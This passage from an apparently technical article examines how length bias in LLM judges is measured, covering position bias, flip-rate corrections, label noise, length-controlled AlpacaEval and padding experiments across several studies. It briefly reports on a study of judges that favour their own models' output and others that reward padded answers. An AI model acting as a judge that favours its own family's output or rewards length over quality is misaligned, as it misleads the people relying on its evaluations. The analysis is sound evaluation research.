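| Strict accuracy, longer preferred | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Strict accuracy, shorter preferred | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| LB | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Same difference in averaged accuracy | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Same difference among agreeing verdicts | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Measured length bias (LB) nearly doubles, although the judge's response to length hasn't changed. Averaged accuracy, the measure that Wei and colleagues reject, changes much less, because it gives half a point to each pair the judge gets right in only one order, which makes up for some of the credit lost to position bias. Accuracy among agreeing verdicts doesn't change. It is the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, P(cc), divided by coverage, the share of pairs where the two verdicts agree, so it leaves out the pairs that position decided.

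The same effect can produce a measured length bias (LB) in a judge that ignores length. If position again decides 10% of pairs in one group and 40% in the other, and the judge is right on 80% of the remaining pairs in both groups, strict accuracy is 0.72 in the first group and 0.48 in the second. LB is the difference, 0.24.

Using agreeing verdicts works only if position decides pairs independently of which response the judge would otherwise have preferred. Suppose that in the second case, the judge would have got most of the position-decided pairs in the shorter-preferred group wrong. Of 100 pairs in that group, position removes 30 wrong verdicts and 10 right ones, leaving 50 right and 10 wrong. Accuracy among agreeing verdicts is then 0.83 in that group, and the difference between the groups shrinks from 0.30 to 0.07. Strict accuracy gives a difference of 0.31, which is nearly correct by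 coincidence.

Position may well decide more pairs in the shorter-preferred group, since a judge that favours length is pulled towards both responses there and may have no strong preference. The extra contradictions would then be partly a result of length bias, and an evaluator may want to count them, but LB can't show how many there are. GPT-4o-mini with the Zheng prompt contradicted itself on about 30% of the summary pairs. If all of those were in the shorter-preferred group, accuracy among agreeing verdicts would differ by only about 0.05 between the groups. If as many as possible were in the other group, the difference would be almost 0.7. The published LB of 0.544 is compatible with both. Reporting the full outcome table for each length group would resolve this.

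### The flip correction and two correct verdicts

Wei and colleagues also correct LB for random flips, but they use the formula for accuracy in one order. That formula doesn't fit an event that requires two correct verdicts (see the section on flip rates).

Their procedure runs each swap pair five times and records whether the judge picked c in both orders. It then uses the rate at which two runs disagree about that combined result as the flip rate. In the earlier example, the true shares were 0.60 for cc, 0.15 for rr and 0.25 for cr, and flips lowered the observed share of cc to 0.51. The combined result differs between runs 22.9% of the time, so the correction gives

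(0.51 − 0.229) / (1 − 0.458) = 0.52

The true value is 0.60. To see the effect on LB, suppose those are the pairs on which people preferred the longer response, and the true shares in the other group are 0.40 for cc, 0.35 for rr and 0.25 for cr.

| | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred | LB |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strict accuracy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Observed | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Corrected by the published procedure | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
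| Corrected by inverting the whole outcome table | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The correction barely changes one accuracy and makes the other worse, so LB goes from too low to too high. Entering the true flip rate of 0.1 in the same formula would give accuracies of 0.51 and 0.31. Both are wrong, but their difference is correct because the errors cancel when the groups have equal shares of contradictory verdicts.

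With the same shares and a flip rate of 0.015, roughly that of GPT-4o, the published procedure overstates LB by about 4%. At 0.044, the estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo, the error is about 13%. The published results therefore still hold, but a noisier judge needs a better method. One is to invert the outcome table separately within each length group, which also gives the coverage needed for the comparison among agreeing verdicts. This method still assumes that all pairs in a group have the same flip rate, which isn't true of real judges.

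### What human labels leave unsettled

Even a perfect calculation of LB compares the judge with people, who can be wrong about quality. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of judges that favour their own models' output, warns that human scores may not fully capture quality and that a model's scores may sometimes be more accurate. The study therefore repeated its analysis with scores from other model families in place of the human ones. Doing the same to measure length bias would be risky, because the study also found that the models' scores rose with length.

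**Raters can have a length bias of their own.** Suppose the longer response is better on 50 of 100 pairs, but raters also choose it on 10 of the other 50. A judge that always picks the better response agrees with the raters on 50 of the 60 pairs where they chose the longer response, and on all 40 where they chose the shorter. Its LB is −0.17, so it seems biased towards short responses, while a judge that copies the raters' mistakes has an LB of 0 and seems unbiased.

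*MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured how much human raters and LLM judges preferred longer responses in conversations with spoken-dialogue systems. The preference was 12.9% for the human raters and 17.3% for the LLM judges. A measure of the judges' bias relative to the human raters counts only the 4.4-point difference. Some of the human preference may be justified, but the figures can't show how much.

**Random mistakes in the labels push LB the other way.** In the summaries, 57.5% of labels favour the longer response. If one label in five is wrong for reasons unrelated to length, the longer response is really better on 62.5% of pairs. Because these pairs are the majority, wrong labels switch more pairs away from the longer response than towards it. A judge that always picks the better response would match 87% of the labels that favour the longer response but only 71% of those that favour the shorter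 one, giving an LB of 0.16.

That is close to the average LB of 0.18 for the summary judges with published figures, though label noise has a smaller effect when the judge also makes mistakes. On the conversations, the same rate of wrong labels would produce an LB of only 0.12, well below the average of 0.34. Label noise could therefore explain much of the bias on the summaries, but much less of it on the conversations.

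**One group can contain more close pairs.** Suppose a judge gets 5% of clear pairs and 40% of close pairs wrong, regardless of length. If 80% of the pairs in the longer-preferred group are clear but only 40% in the other group are, the accuracies are 0.88 and 0.74, and LB is 0.14. This could easily happen if longer responses tend to win by adding something important and shorter ones by being slightly tidier. An evaluator with several raters per pair could check for this by comparing the groups on pairs with the same level of rater agreement.

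Using questions with objectively correct answers avoids the problem of unreliable raters. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes a test that pairs long correct solutions with short wrong ones, and short correct solutions with long wrong ones. In the hardest cases, the correct response is only a final answer and the wrong one is a long chain of reasoning. Some pairs may still be harder to judge than others, because an error may be harder to find in a long solution than in a short one.

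### Removing the difference in length

Another approach is to remove the length difference, either in the calculation or in the responses themselves. The best-known calculation adjusts results from AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which a judge compares each chatbot's answers with those of a fixed reference model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts the judge's preference from the chatbot, the question and the difference in length, then recalculated each win rate with the length difference set to zero.

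Suppose a chatbot wins 60% of its comparisons and the equation attributes the whole lead to length, giving a corrected win rate of 50%. If half of that length effect came from useful information in the longer answers, a fair figure would be about 55%. The equation can't separate the effect of useful information from length bias, because its estimate of the length effect comes from the same verdicts.

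When four judges compared the first drafts of Zarei and colleagues' science-news summaries, the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs with a decided winner. Winners were 13 to 14 words longer than losers on average. The researchers then required every summary to be within 10% of a target length of one tenth of the article's length.

When asked for a specific length, GPT-OSS-120b met the target on 60% of its first drafts and GLM-4.5-Air on only 7%. So a program counted the words, reported how far off the draft was and asked for a revision, up to 100 times. All but 4 of the 800 summaries reached the target range, and the other 4 were within 17% of their targets.

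With the revised summaries, the longer one won about 57% of the time (54.7% to 59.1%, depending on the judge). The average length difference between winners and losers fell to about one word, but this average counts a shorter winner as negative, so individual pairs could still differ by more. For an 800-word article, summaries of 72 and 88 words would both pass. These differences may be one reason the longer summary still won more than half the time.

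The fall from 74% to 57% shows that the judges' choices depended heavily on the extra length or on something that came with it. It doesn't show that 17 points of the original preference were bias, because thirteen words can hold another finding or a qualification, and a model that has to remove them may lose something useful. Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revision can change the content, and they had no human ratings to check whether quality changed. This uncertainty matters less when comparing summarisers that must all meet the same word limit, because the limit is part of the task.

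### Changing length while keeping the content

To isolate the effect of length, an experiment has to change the number of words and nothing else that could affect the verdict. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, had a model lengthen one of two answers to maths and science questions while preserving its meaning, then checked whether the judge's verdict changed. This method needs no human labels for the individual pairs. But a changed verdict doesn't show whether the original one was right, and the test would also count a random flip as bias.

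In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with pairs of responses that had a human preference label. They had Gemini-2.0-Flash shorten the better response and lengthen the worse one, keeping everything else the same where possible. They kept only the new pairs on which Gemini-2.5-Pro still agreed with the human label. They then measured the percentage of originally correct verdicts that became wrong.

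| Judge | Accuracy before rewriting | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 84.9 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9 | 22.5 |
| o4-mini | 89.0 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.5 | 41.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.3 | 66.0 |
| Auto-J-13B | 73.5 | 73.8 |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor predictor of how it will handle padding. Before the rewriting, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than Claude-3.7-Sonnet, but nearly three times as many of its correct verdicts became wrong afterwards. Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically for judging, did worst.

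Random flipping may account for much of the low figures. If a judge changes 5% of its verdicts when given the same prompt again, it would score about 5% here even without any length bias. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude-3.7-Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from correct to wrong but also 291 from wrong to correct, even though the edits were designed to favour the wrong response. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, an imbalance that chance alone can't explain.

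The filter kept only 291 of the 500 pairs the researchers sampled for length, the fewest for any of the twelve biases. It presumably removed some pairs because the rewriting had really made the better response worse. But Gemini-2.5-Pro may also have rejected pairs because the padding swayed its own verdict, in which case the remaining pairs understate the length bias of similar judges. The filter also checks only which response is better, not by how much. Shortening a good answer can leave it only slightly better than the other response, which may explain some of the new errors.

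Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, lengthened 50 answers to about 2.8 times their original length. The judges could call a tie, which was the expected verdict. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

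A second set contained 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, which rules out a simple preference for short answers. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o distinguished complete answers from truncated ones without favoring padded answers.

With 50 pairs, though, the standard error can be as high as 0.14, so Claude's −0.12 doesn't establish a preference for brevity. Position may also have affected the scores, because they come from one order only and the longer answer was in the first slot on 34 of the 50 pairs. A judge that always picked the first slot would score +0.36. Soumik found a position bias of 0.04 or less on pairs of identical answers, but a judge can call identical answers a tie and still favour a slot when the answers differ. Running these pairs in both orders would show whether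 position affected the scores.

The expected verdict is also open to dispute. Soumik treats an answer and its expanded version as equally good, whereas Zheng and colleagues counted a preference for the padded version of a list as a failure. For a reader who wants a quick answer, a version that uses three times the words to give the same facts is worse, so a score below zero would be correct. But a beginner might find the longer version easier to follow.

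One way to separate length bias from quality is to ask people to judge the edited pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared human and model preferences on pairs in which one response was a copy of the other, rewritten to increase a single feature such as length, jargon or vagueness. The LLM judges' preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness. Because people and judges saw the same controlled change, differences in content are less likely to distort this comparison than LB, which compares two length groups. The comparison still measures bias relative to the raters, so it can show that a judge rewards padding more than they do, but it can't show that the raters' preferences are right.
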